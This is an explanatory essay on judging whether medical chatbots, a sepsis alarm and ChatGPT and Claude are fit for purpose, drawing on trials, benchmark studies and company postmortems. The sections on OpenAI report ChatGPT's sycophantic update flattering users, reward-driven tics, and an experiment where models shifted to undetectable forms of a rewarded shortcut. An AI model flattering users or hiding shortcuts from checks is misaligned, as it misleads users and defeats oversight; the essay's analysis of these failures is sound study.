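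Bean, Payne and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and participants mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

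The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34 per cent of these were correct. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. The scoring did not penalise wrong conditions, so a participant who listed every condition the model mentioned would have been right about 69 per cent of the time.

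The participants were not ill, and far more capable models have appeared since 2024. Bean, Payne and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) but say it is unclear whether the people using them will too. A model that asked about missing symptoms could presumably recover some of the first loss. Reducing the second would call for answers that make clearer which suggestion matters most.

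### Why exams and simulated patients gave no warning

To see whether an exam would have predicted these results, the researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly reached the human pass mark of about 60 per cent. But these scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored over 80 per cent on a topic where its users scored under 20 per cent.

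An exam question states the relevant facts in medical language. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out that the examiner has completed the case before the model sees it. In a conversation, the patient has to decide which facts to mention, and a patient who doesn't know that a stiff neck is important may leave it out. An exam also ends when the model answers, so it cannot measure what a worried person does after getting three suggestions, two of which are wrong.

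Simulated patients test a chatbot in conversation, but they predicted people's results poorly. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use plain language and no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time and chose the right service 57.3 per cent of the time, both higher than the human participants. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right service or all ten chose a wrong one. Their success in naming conditions was unrelated to people's success in the same scenario. Their success in choosing a service was weakly related to people's, and a rise of ten points among simulated patients corresponded to a rise of two or three points among people.

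### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to measure

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test result is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the benchmark articles, 53 per cent offered some evidence of construct validity. About 78 per cent defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

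In one of their examples, examiners who ban calculators from a mathematics exam choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Yet, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself. In De Jong and De Haro's terms, this treats success at the direct aim, such as answering exam questions, as success at the ultimate aim.

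The format of a test can also change its result. An earlier study reported that ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for consumers, underestimated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of emergencies. That figure came from only four case descriptions, each in 16 variants, and the prompts made the model choose one of four letters without asking questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used their own asthma emergency to test five other models, each 25 times with the four letters and 25 times with free answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the right letter but recommended emergency care in all 25 free answers. GPT-5.2 was right 4 times with letters and 25 times without, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

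A second experiment complicates the idea that natural conversation gives a truer and more favourable picture. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the earlier study's 60 case descriptions. Accuracy was 81.8 per cent with the original prompts and 78.7 per cent when the cases were rewritten as a patient's message and the models answered freely. On the four emergencies, the share of answers that underestimated the urgency rose from 17 to 50 per cent. In every free answer counted as a failure on these emergencies, the model had told the patient to be seen the same day, which the scoring treated as "within 24 to 48 hours" and not "emergency department now". In many free answers, the advice also depended on something the model asked the patient to check, and a test with a single message can't score what would happen next.

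A failure rate like 51.6 per cent therefore depends on the prompt and the scoring rule as well as the model. These experiments had no human users, so they do not show whether people would do better with the newer models than participants in the Oxford trial did with the older ones.

### An alarm for sepsis

The sepsis alarm is a much simpler system than a chatbot. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released it in 2018. The first version used logistic regression, which combines a patient's data in a weighted sum, to produce a risk score from 0 to 100. It updated the score throughout the hospital stay. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 or more triggered an alert, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

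Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores from 38,455 stays at that hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They found an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.63. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. That review pooled three outside studies and arrived at 0.65.

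The alarm missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 per cent, although it went off in 18 per cent of all stays. About 12 per cent of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received antibiotics in time, so the alarm might have helped one patient for every 38 stays in which it went off.

A member of the Michigan team said Epic's own analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had relied on billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and not meaningful to patients or hospitals.

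Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then tested whether the alarm identified sepsis that doctors did not already suspect. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and counted only scores produced before certain moments. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis. In 85 per cent of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

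| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians first acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Kamran and colleagues suspect that the model did badly before treatment because antibiotics were one of its inputs. If so, its score rose partly because a doctor had already decided to treat the patient. Prediction is also harder early on, when less is known about the patient. The researchers built a simple comparison model that used no clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, but a good part of that drop probably reflects the general difficulty of early prediction.

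### A better model and the arithmetic of rare conditions

Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version is trained on local data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. It stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only scores produced before clinicians acted, so the new version seems to give real warning. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used it, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original.

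Even so, most alerts were false. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of alerts were correct. The reason is that sepsis is uncommon. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom an alarm flags, specificity is the share of patients without it whom the alarm leaves alone, and prevalence is the share of all patients who have it. Then

share of alerts that are correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

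At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, sensitivity was 60 per cent, specificity 94 per cent and prevalence about 3.5 per cent. The table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 patients at this prevalence and at two invented ones.

| Prevalence | Patients with sepsis | Correct alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 480 | 71% |
| 3.5% | 350 | 210 | 579 | 27% |
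| 0.5% | 50 | 30 | 597 | 5% |

In a ward where a fifth of patients develop sepsis, a nurse who responds to an alert will usually find that it was justified. In a ward where only one patient in 200 develops it, the nurse will respond to about twenty false alerts for each real case and will probably start to ignore them. The AUROC can be the same in all three rows because it doesn't depend on how common the condition is, so a hospital that chose the alarm on this figure alone could not tell which row applied to it.

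How rare a condition is also depends on the length of time considered. Few patients develop sepsis in any given four hours. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted an alert as correct only if sepsis followed within four hours, staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one case. Over the whole hospital stay, they would have had to check 4 to 8.

### What a judgement of fitness has to take into account

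As with the haemorrhage detector, the verdict on either system can change while the system stays the same, for example when the aim changes. The first sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.87 when researchers counted every score until discharge. This might be good enough for a hospital counting last year's sepsis cases, but not for one that wants an early warning. EU law reflects this by tying its rules to a system's "intended purpose".

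Fitness for purpose also depends on the user. GPT-4o could name a relevant condition when it had the whole scenario, so it might be more suitable for a doctor who can write a complete case summary than for a patient who can't. Similarly, a sepsis alarm with mediocre predictions may still be useful if it reaches someone who can act on it quickly. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reported from a randomised trial that emergency patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see Epic's sepsis alerts. The trial predates the second version of the alarm, and the alerts went to pharmacists as well as to doctors and other providers.

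Whether a model suits a setting depends on more than how common the condition is there. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the second version needed an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so neither hospital could safely have copied the other's. In the first hour, the model cannot give reliable scores without a blood count. At Michigan, 30 per cent of sepsis cases began within that hour and before a blood count was available, and no choice of threshold would have helped those patients.

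Finally, someone has to choose a measure of success. A good measure compares the system with what people would do without it. The Oxford trial compared chatbots with search engines and the NHS website, and the Michigan researchers compared the alarm with doctors' suspicions of sepsis. User approval is a poor substitute for such a comparison. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people rated three chatbots' medical answers about equally, while five physicians saw clear differences in the answers' accuracy and potential for harm.

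### Judging a use without knowing the workings

None of these four considerations requires knowledge of a system's internals, which fits a broader argument by De Jong and De Haro. They point out that debates about a technology's impact are mostly about the consequences of using it. To foresee those consequences, people have to imagine what the technology could be used for, which depends on what it can do, so they often don't need to know how it works inside or how to operate it.

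The objection is that a hidden mechanism may carry risks that capabilities alone don't reveal. De Jong and De Haro reply that many people can't easily acquire technical knowledge. They add that people with other kinds of understanding should ideally contribute their own analyses, and that recognising the importance of functional understanding can open the debate to more people. This is a good reason not to exclude the public from such debates, but it doesn't show that a judgement made without technical knowledge will be correct, and a hospital needs to know whether the judgement is correct before it installs an alarm.

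The chatbot trial supports De Jong and De Haro's argument. Bean, Payne and colleagues found both the failure and the points in the conversation where it arose without looking inside the models. Knowing the models' weights would not have told them which symptoms people leave out. However, their findings cover only three models from 2024. To find out whether they also apply to a newer model, a health service would have to run another trial or know which features of the old models contributed to the losses, and knowing that takes some design understanding.

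The sepsis alarm is a harder case because it seems to have had the kind of hidden mechanism the objection describes. A hospital that saw only the AUROC of 0.87 would have had no reason to suspect that the score partly reflected its own doctors' decisions. But Wong, Otles and colleagues had already used the alerts and treatment records in 2021 to show that the alarm rarely picked out patients whom doctors had not treated in time. Kamran and colleagues also needed only the alarm's scores and the times of clinicians' orders for their main test.

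Knowing that antibiotics were an input gave researchers a reason to look at the timing and a likely explanation for what they found. This is shallow design knowledge, like the facts about the wiring that helped people operate Kieras and Bovair's control panel. A list of inputs alone would not have shown whether the alarm worked before clinicians acted, because the second version still uses medication records and its performance before clinicians acted was good.

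Functional understanding can therefore be enough to judge a system when someone can measure its performance in actual use and compare that with what people would do without it. The objection is strongest for failures too rare for such a measurement to catch. A trial with 600 responses per group would almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, and perhaps only someone who knows how the system was made would have a reason to look for it.

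## Two faults from training in ChatGPT: flattery and goblins

Pre-release tests can miss even a common fault if none of them measures it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. That November, OpenAI's staff found that ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins far more often than before. The company published an investigation of each fault and traced both to the rewards it used in training.

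### What went into the April update

The update changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes such updates. Reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The signals' relative weights shape the model's behavior. Engineers often test many small changes separately, then combine them into one update.

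The April update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier conversations) and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them, and a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as tailoring answers to the quirks of the people who judge them, so that the answers look better without actually improving.

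### What the tests showed

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts, generally gave good results, including those on behaviour. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a release tracked sycophancy, although the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The update flattered ordinary users, while the safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

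The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their responses to it with responses to the old one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that OpenAI had narrowed many candidates down to a handful, and that a version called HH stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it each day.

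Expert testers were less happy. These experienced staff talk to each model before launch, and some said that this one felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss its sycophancy.

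OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users who had tried it liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over the expert testers.

The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers and came back for more, but OpenAI needed to know whether the answers were good for them. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company didn't measure whether the answers were sycophantic. In De Jong and De Haro's terms, the update met a direct aim, users' approval, but missed the ultimate one. The A/B test was also a poor check on this update because its measures included users' ratings, which had just become part of the reward. An answer that won undeserved approval in training could easily win it again in the test.

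### How OpenAI undid the update

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users quickly complained on social media. When one mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Fortune described a screenshot in which ChatGPT warmly encouraged someone who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet. People who post complaints are probably less representative of all users than the people in an A/B test. But a flattering answer is easy to like on its own, and the habit becomes obvious only when ChatGPT gives the same praise to a deliberately bad idea.

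Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT's software places before every conversation. Willison (2025) published both versions. The old one instructed the model to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one instructed it to be direct and avoid flattery.

Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, announced the new prompt as a first fix and wrongly blamed the old one for the behaviour. OpenAI later confirmed that the old prompt's phrase about the user's vibe had not caused the fault, and other observers reported that the phrase had been there for much longer. The new prompt was still a reasonable stopgap, because an instruction not to flatter may reduce flattery whatever its cause.

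On Monday, OpenAI began a rollback, replacing the current version with an earlier one. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI needed a stored copy of an older model and some reason to think that it behaved better, but did not need to know which part of the update was at fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company decided on Sunday to revert, before its teams met on Monday to work out what had gone wrong.

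### What OpenAI worked out afterwards

OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said briefly that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new signal from users' ratings had probably amplified the shift.

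A calculation with invented numbers shows how harmless-looking changes can add up to a fault. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.30 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the total by 0.12 in favour of flattery. With only one of the changes, the frank answer keeps its lead:

0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18

With all three, the flattering answer scores higher:

0.30 − 3 × 0.12 = −0.06

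The combined update would therefore train the model to flatter, even though separate tests of the three changes had raised no alarm.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation. Staff had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, and discovered this when they examined the ingredients of HH. Neither explanation rests on a published experiment. The most direct test would be to repeat the training without the ratings signal and see whether the flattery disappeared, but OpenAI does not report doing this. It did find that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

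To prevent a recurrence, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results looked good. It also said it would revise its use of feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Its rival Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agreed that the company should have had such tests, but asked what they would have shown and whether the rollback had really fixed ChatGPT.

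Restoring an earlier version fixed the flattery only in part. That version, known as GG, dated from late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of those people died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the crises a less flattering model would have prevented. In August, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder.

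### The spread of the goblins

In its first statement on the flattery, OpenAI also promised to let users choose between several personalities. Training for one of these, called Nerdy, led to the second fault, which the company investigated in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, so staff began to check its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to count those too. Use of "goblin" had risen 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52 per cent. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

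Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis linked them to users who had selected the Nerdy personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, which made goblins nearly 80 times as frequent per response in Nerdy as elsewhere. If the models had picked up an internet fashion, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across personalities.

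Part of the explanation was Nerdy's system prompt, in which OpenAI instructed the model to be a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. But goblins had also become more common from one model to the next, so the company suspected that training was amplifying the habit. With the help of Codex, its coding agent, it took answers that models had produced during reinforcement learning and compared the reward scores of those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of answers to the same task without either word. The signal that stood out was the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style, which scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

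This is good evidence that the reward favoured answers that mentioned goblins, but weaker evidence that it favoured the word itself, because those answers may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing each "goblin" with a plain word and scoring the answers again could separate the two possibilities, but OpenAI does not report such a test. The 76.2 per cent is a share of datasets, so it does not show how large the advantage was in any of them.

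The Nerdy reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, yet the model also mentioned goblins without that personality. When OpenAI tracked the word during training, mentions without the Nerdy prompt started lower but rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. This is probably because the same weights produce both kinds of answer, so an adjustment that makes a word more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others.

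Reused outputs could then reinforce the habit. Developers often reuse answers that a model produced during reinforcement learning as sample answers in a later round of training. If the reward has already made goblins more common in those answers, the next round teaches the model to mention them more readily. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the sample answers for GPT-5.5. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI does not estimate how much of the spread came from this loop and how much from the original reward.

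### Four repairs and their reach

OpenAI made four repairs, each of which acted on a different part of the system.

| Repair | What it could reach | What it could not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy personality | The setting behind two-thirds of the mentions | The habit in other answers |
| Removing the reward that favoured creatures | Later training | Models already trained with it |
| Filtering creature words out of training data | The loop through reused outputs | Related habits without a telltale word |
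| Telling GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention creatures | A finished model, immediately | The model's weights |

GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins and gremlins less often after OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. Users noticed it too. Futurism's *Creature Feature* cites one who said Codex had used the phrase "goblin with a flashlight" in connection with a bug fix.

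For GPT-5.5, OpenAI resorted to an instruction, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant. The ban appeared twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026). OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the ban, for users who want the creature references. The command makes sense only if GPT-5.5 still has the habit and the instruction suppresses it.

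### Whether the goblin repair was superficial

Some critics thought the repair treated only the symptom. eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* reports that Andy Berman, chief executive of Runlayer, complained that the habit had spread to every personality and that OpenAI's fix was a system prompt. *The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly describes the fix as asking the model nicely.

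This fairly describes what OpenAI did for GPT-5.5, but it leaves out the changes to the reward and the training data, which address the cause OpenAI had identified. An instruction is also a proportionate remedy for a mostly harmless habit in a finished model. It takes effect at once and is easy to withdraw, whereas further training costs more and may change other behaviour. A fairer complaint is that OpenAI had not shown that the deeper repair worked. Its April 2026 account gave no results for a model trained from the start without the faulty reward.

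*The goblins are the paperclips* also makes the more serious criticism that people noticed this fault only because it took the form of a single noun, which anyone can search for. A reward could also change how often a model uses a tool, or how confident it is in its answers, and counting words would not reveal this. The essay gives no measurements to support its guess that such hidden effects are much more common than visible ones. But OpenAI's investigation gives some support to the worry that faults go unnoticed. Staff first counted mentions of goblins because one researcher happened to have seen a few, and the count did not alarm them.

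Experimental evidence also suggests that suppressing the visible part of a fault can leave the rest in place. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), researchers trained models with a reward that favoured both the intended behaviour and an undesired short cut. A classifier could detect only some forms of the short cut. When the researchers penalised the answers it caught, the models ended up using the undetectable forms at a high rate. Adler had raised a similar concern about flattery in an interview for Goldman's *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025), saying that a model told not to be sycophantic may learn to avoid sycophancy only when it would be obvious.

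OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins, whereas the researchers kept the faulty reward and added a penalty, so the experiment is not direct evidence against OpenAI's repair. But it suggests that only filtering out the words would have been risky, because with the Nerdy reward still in place, the model might have developed another tic that scored just as well.

### Why one fault could be rolled back and the other could not

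OpenAI could not correct a learned habit the way engineers correct faulty code. It could undo most of the flattery by restoring the previous version, which was still available, because the flattery had come largely from one update. The goblin habit developed over several models, so removing it by rollback would probably have meant returning to a model older than GPT-5.1 and losing the improvements made since.

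The return to GG shows that even a rollback requires some functional understanding. OpenAI needed to know more than how to switch between versions, because it had to decide how much flattery it would tolerate in exchange for better mathematics and coding.

A rollback also does not prevent the fault from returning. If OpenAI had restored the older GPT-4o and then trained its next update with the same rewards in the same proportions, the new model would probably have flattered users too. To prevent this, OpenAI's engineers had to know which changes to the training had caused the flattery. For the goblins, they had to find the reward and the reused data responsible. Both tasks required design understanding, specifically of the training process. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher quoted by Goldman, expected that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how developers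 build and train models.

Neither of OpenAI's detailed accounts describes anyone tracing the model's internals. For the flattery, staff reviewed what had gone into the update. For the goblins, they counted words, compared the scores of training outputs and searched the training data. OpenAI learned enough from this to change how it trained later models, but not how GPT-5.5 had stored the goblin habit. Staff would have needed to know that to remove the habit from the weights directly.

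## Three server faults that degraded Claude in 2025

A chatbot can also get worse without any change to its weights. In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had declined since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, replied that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote, in a comment that Willison saved.

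In August 2025, three faults in the software around Anthropic's models made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic explained the faults in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025). At the time, it was running Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, each of which needed its own optimisations. Customers could reach the models through Anthropic's own service or through two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

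### Requests on the wrong servers

On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began sending about 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the servers, and unintentionally misdirected many more. The share peaked at 16 per cent on 31 August. McAllister describes the resulting answers only as degraded.

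About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect that many users because each user sends many requests. If every request had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have a 30 per cent chance of having at least one misrouted.

The chances were not independent from one request to the next, because the routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages probably went there too, so some users got one bad answer after another while others saw nothing unusual. Misrouting was much rarer on the cloud platforms, where it peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and affected less than 0.0004 per cent of requests on Vertex AI. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling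 out the fix on 18 September.

### Thai characters in English answers

On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on its TPU servers. An optimisation meant to speed up text generation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. People who wrote in English sometimes found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers identified it and restored the earlier configuration. They also added a test for unexpected characters to their pre-release checks.

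*Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes an earlier notice in which Anthropic said that an update to the software that runs the model had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, and that the company had reversed the update. The dates match, so this was probably the same fault. If so, anyone who read the notice on 30 August could have believed the problem was over while Sonnet 4 was still affected.

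### How the most probable word went missing

The compiler fault affected the code that picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns. Drawing one of the thousands of improbable tokens would produce nonsense, so Claude's software uses top-p sampling. This method draws only from the most probable tokens, taking just enough of them for their combined probability to reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999.

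To do this, the software has to rank the tokens, which is slow because each model is spread over dozens of chips. Anthropic therefore used approximate top-k, a shortcut that finds the most probable tokens quickly but may make mistakes among the least probable ones. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the shortcut drop the most probable token.

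The table shows the effect with invented numbers for a text that begins "The capital of France is", at a threshold of 0.99.

| Next token | Model's probability | Chance of selection normally | Chance of selection with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 90% | 90.9% | 0% |
| a | 4% | 4.0% | 44.4% |
| located | 3% | 3.0% | 33.3% |
| the | 2% | 2.0% | 22.2% |

The model's own computation is identical in both cases.

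Engineers had noticed signs of the bug in December 2024, when the most probable token occasionally vanished on TPUs at temperature zero, a setting at which the software should always choose that token. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. Claude's models compute probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to the more precise 32-bit format, which the chips handle faster. To simplify, suppose one step calculates the highest probability as 0.4010, and the next searches a list rounded to 16 bits for a token with at least that probability. The same token is listed there at 0.4004, so the software drops it.

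On 26 August 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite that dealt with the rounding problem, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding the bug in approximate top-k. The engineers understood the rounding problem well but still wrongly predicted what would happen if they removed the workaround.

Whether the bug appeared depended on how many requests a server was processing together, which operations ran before and after, and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The engineers eventually produced a short program that gave the right result on ordinary processors and the wrong one on TPUs, and they sent it to the compiler's developers at Google.

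Engineers first saw the fault in Haiku 3.5, a small model, and undid the change there on 4 September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public incident log, records that it added Opus 3 to the list of affected models only on 12 September. The engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too, as a precaution. They then replaced the shortcut with an exact ranking, which they found no longer slowed the chips down much. McAllister gives a share of affected requests only for the misrouting, so we cannot tell which of the three faults did the most damage.

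### Why the tests missed the faults

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting. One reason, according to McAllister, is that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". If a stray character breaks a program and the model corrects it a few steps later, the finished program passes the test, even though a user watching would have seen the error.

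The evaluations were also too noisy. If a model normally answers 80 per cent of 500 test questions correctly, its score has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points from chance alone. A fault that ruined 0.8 per cent of answers would lower the score by only 0.64 points. To detect that drop with reasonable confidence, Anthropic would have needed roughly 31,000 questions before the fault and the same number after it. A test that bypassed the live routing software could not have caught the misrouting at all. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems its customers use.

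The complaints were confusing because three overlapping faults produced different symptoms in different models at different rates. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change to load balancing. The company had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes.

Anthropic's privacy controls also made the faults harder to investigate, because they limit engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. Most users would probably want to keep these controls despite this drawback. McAllister promises better tools for investigating complaints that respect the controls, and asks users to keep reporting problems.

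People who used Claude every day had enough operational understanding to notice that it was failing at things it used to do well. They could not tell a routing error from a deliberate switch to something cheaper, and Anthropic explicitly denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. Willison noted that such complaints are often unfounded, which partly excuses Anthropic for treating the first ones as normal variation. In its incident log, though, Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs.

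All the repairs were to routing, configuration and the code that selects tokens. OpenAI had to change its training to deal with the goblins, but retraining would not have helped here, because a new model on the same servers would also have lost its most probable tokens.

### Claude Code in 2026

In spring 2026, users complained about Claude again. According to Fortune (2026), a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and some users said they felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. This time Anthropic quickly confirmed that the servers and the API (the interface through which other programs send requests to a model) were working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the trouble to three changes to the product built on top of them.

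One fault was a deliberate choice. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users preferred the better results, but most left the setting at medium even after Anthropic added notices about it. The company reversed the decision on 7 April. The software had worked as intended, but Anthropic had misjudged what users wanted from the tool, which is a matter of functional understanding.

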